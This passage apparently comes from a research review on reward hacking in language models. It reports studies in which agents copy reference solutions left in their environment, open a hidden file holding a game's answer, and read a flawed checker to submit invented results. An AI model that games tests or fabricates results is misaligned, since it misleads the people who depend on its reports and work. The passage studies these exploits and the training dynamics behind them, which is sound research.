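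Knowledge from text can also be wrong. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received a high hidden reward because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

#### Reference solutions left in the environment

In a larger case, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task at once. In one of them, CodeWorld, the agent has to add features to an existing program and succeeds only if all tests pass. In an early run, agents copied finished code they found elsewhere in their environment in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. Attempts with copied code were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as the others.

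The tasks were hard enough to make such an exploit valuable. In the researchers' screening, a similar model failed all eight attempts at about 83% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare each attempt with the average of the other seven in its group and do not divide by the standard deviation, so a lone success gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/7. If the only success comes from copied code, all the positive credit goes to copying.

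Their method of choosing tasks could make the exploit recur sooner. It reserves 60% of the sampling for tasks the model has solved at least once, and favours those with a success rate of about 25%. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets about 80 times the weight of a task solved every time. This consolidates a new skill efficiently, but if the first success came from an exploit, it would consolidate the exploit too.

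An agent typing at random would almost never produce the many correct commands needed to search a computer for finished code, so prior knowledge must have contributed to the first occurrences. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models copied code before training, so their figures do not show how much reinforcement increased the copying. They later removed the copies of the finished code, which lowers p for this exploit to zero whatever the model knows.

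### Repeating an exploit from memory

A language model can also learn from an exploit without updating its parameters, because its context (the text it currently has available) can include a record of earlier episodes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and had software record when a model used one. They did not train the models. In one experiment, each model played ten rounds of the word-guessing game Wordle in a row, with all earlier rounds kept in its context. The researchers hid a file containing the secret word among the files the model could read.

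Two of the five models never used the file. The other three played 20 series each. They often took several rounds to open the file for the first time, but after that they almost always opened it again. One success was usually enough because the model could read in its context what had worked, whereas exploits in the reinforcement-learning experiments of Lyu and colleagues took hold only after hundreds of rewarded responses.

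This learning lasts only as long as the memory. Training would have to reinforce the habit to make it permanent, and persistent memory would help because the model would repeat the behavior in later rounds of an episode, giving training more instances to reinforce.

A model's first use of the exploit depended on how specific its information was. In a separate test, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the file. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened it in all 30 runs when the prompt gave its location and in none when they had to look for it. Both models could read a file and use the answer, so they lacked either the location or a tendency to search for it. Most models also cheated more often when the honest task was harder, for example when they had two guesses instead of six.

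These results reflect prior knowledge and some exploration during the games, not reinforcement by the games' rewards, because the models' parameters did not change as they played. Earlier reinforcement learning may have shaped the models' tendency to search, but the experiment does not separate its effect from pretraining's. Roth and colleagues also note that a model may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat, although repeated use of the file makes this less likely.

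### Tampering that training has never rewarded

Whether a model can find an exploit through its own knowledge matters for a wider debate about what reinforcement learning produces. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly. Turner argues that we should not expect training to produce such an agent by default, and a note added in 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Applied to tampering with the reward, the argument runs as follows:

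1. Reward changes the agent only through updates, which strengthen whatever produced the rewarded actions.
2. If the agent has never tampered with its reward, no update has strengthened tampering on account of the reward it would bring.
3. The fact that tampering would earn a great deal of reward therefore does not lead training to favour it.

This is the sampling condition, and the first two steps follow from the policy-gradient formula. The conclusion holds only as long as the model has not tried tampering. It also does not rule out generalisation, since rewards for other behaviour can make tampering more likely, as the puzzle experiments suggest.

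The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The post is a request for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. In a related exchange, another participant cited the exploits of language models as evidence that these models optimise reward. But Turner's argument also predicts that an exploit will become more frequent if a model tries it during training and receives reward for it, so such cases do not show whether the model was pursuing reward.

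Another reply is that the first two steps are correct but offer less protection than claimed. A knowledgeable model may reason its way to tampering before any update has rewarded it, much as a planner can carry out an exploit on purpose the first time. Ordinary reinforcement can then strengthen the behavior. The model does not have to value reward to tamper. It may only be trying to pass a test and conclude that changing the test is the easiest way.

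Thaman provides some evidence that models reason in this way. The benchmark gives 13 models multi-step tasks with tools, and its prompt does not mention cheating or monitoring. In 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified what it did. In one episode, a model that had to train and evaluate a classifier read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented results. It described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. A model can infer such a shortcut from the checking program, so it does not need thousands of random attempts before first using it.

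A model that reasons about an exploit in writing may still have been rewarded for similar behaviour earlier. Many of the models had already gone through reinforcement learning, which may have rewarded looking for shortcuts. Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples after pretraining, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. This suggests that knowledge from pretraining is often not enough to produce exploits, and that later training affects whether a model uses that knowledge. The two models' training after pretraining also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

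The reply therefore holds only for a model that has enough information to work out the exploit and is inclined to use it. In the original faulty game, a model cannot discover the 20 presses by reasoning alone. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the models could see the information, but six of the eight still did not learn to cheat without examples.

Knowledge of an exploit can also make p smaller. A model that recognises an exploit could avoid it, and training would then have no rewarded use of the exploit to reinforce. For such a model, p therefore also depends on how earlier training has inclined it to behave.
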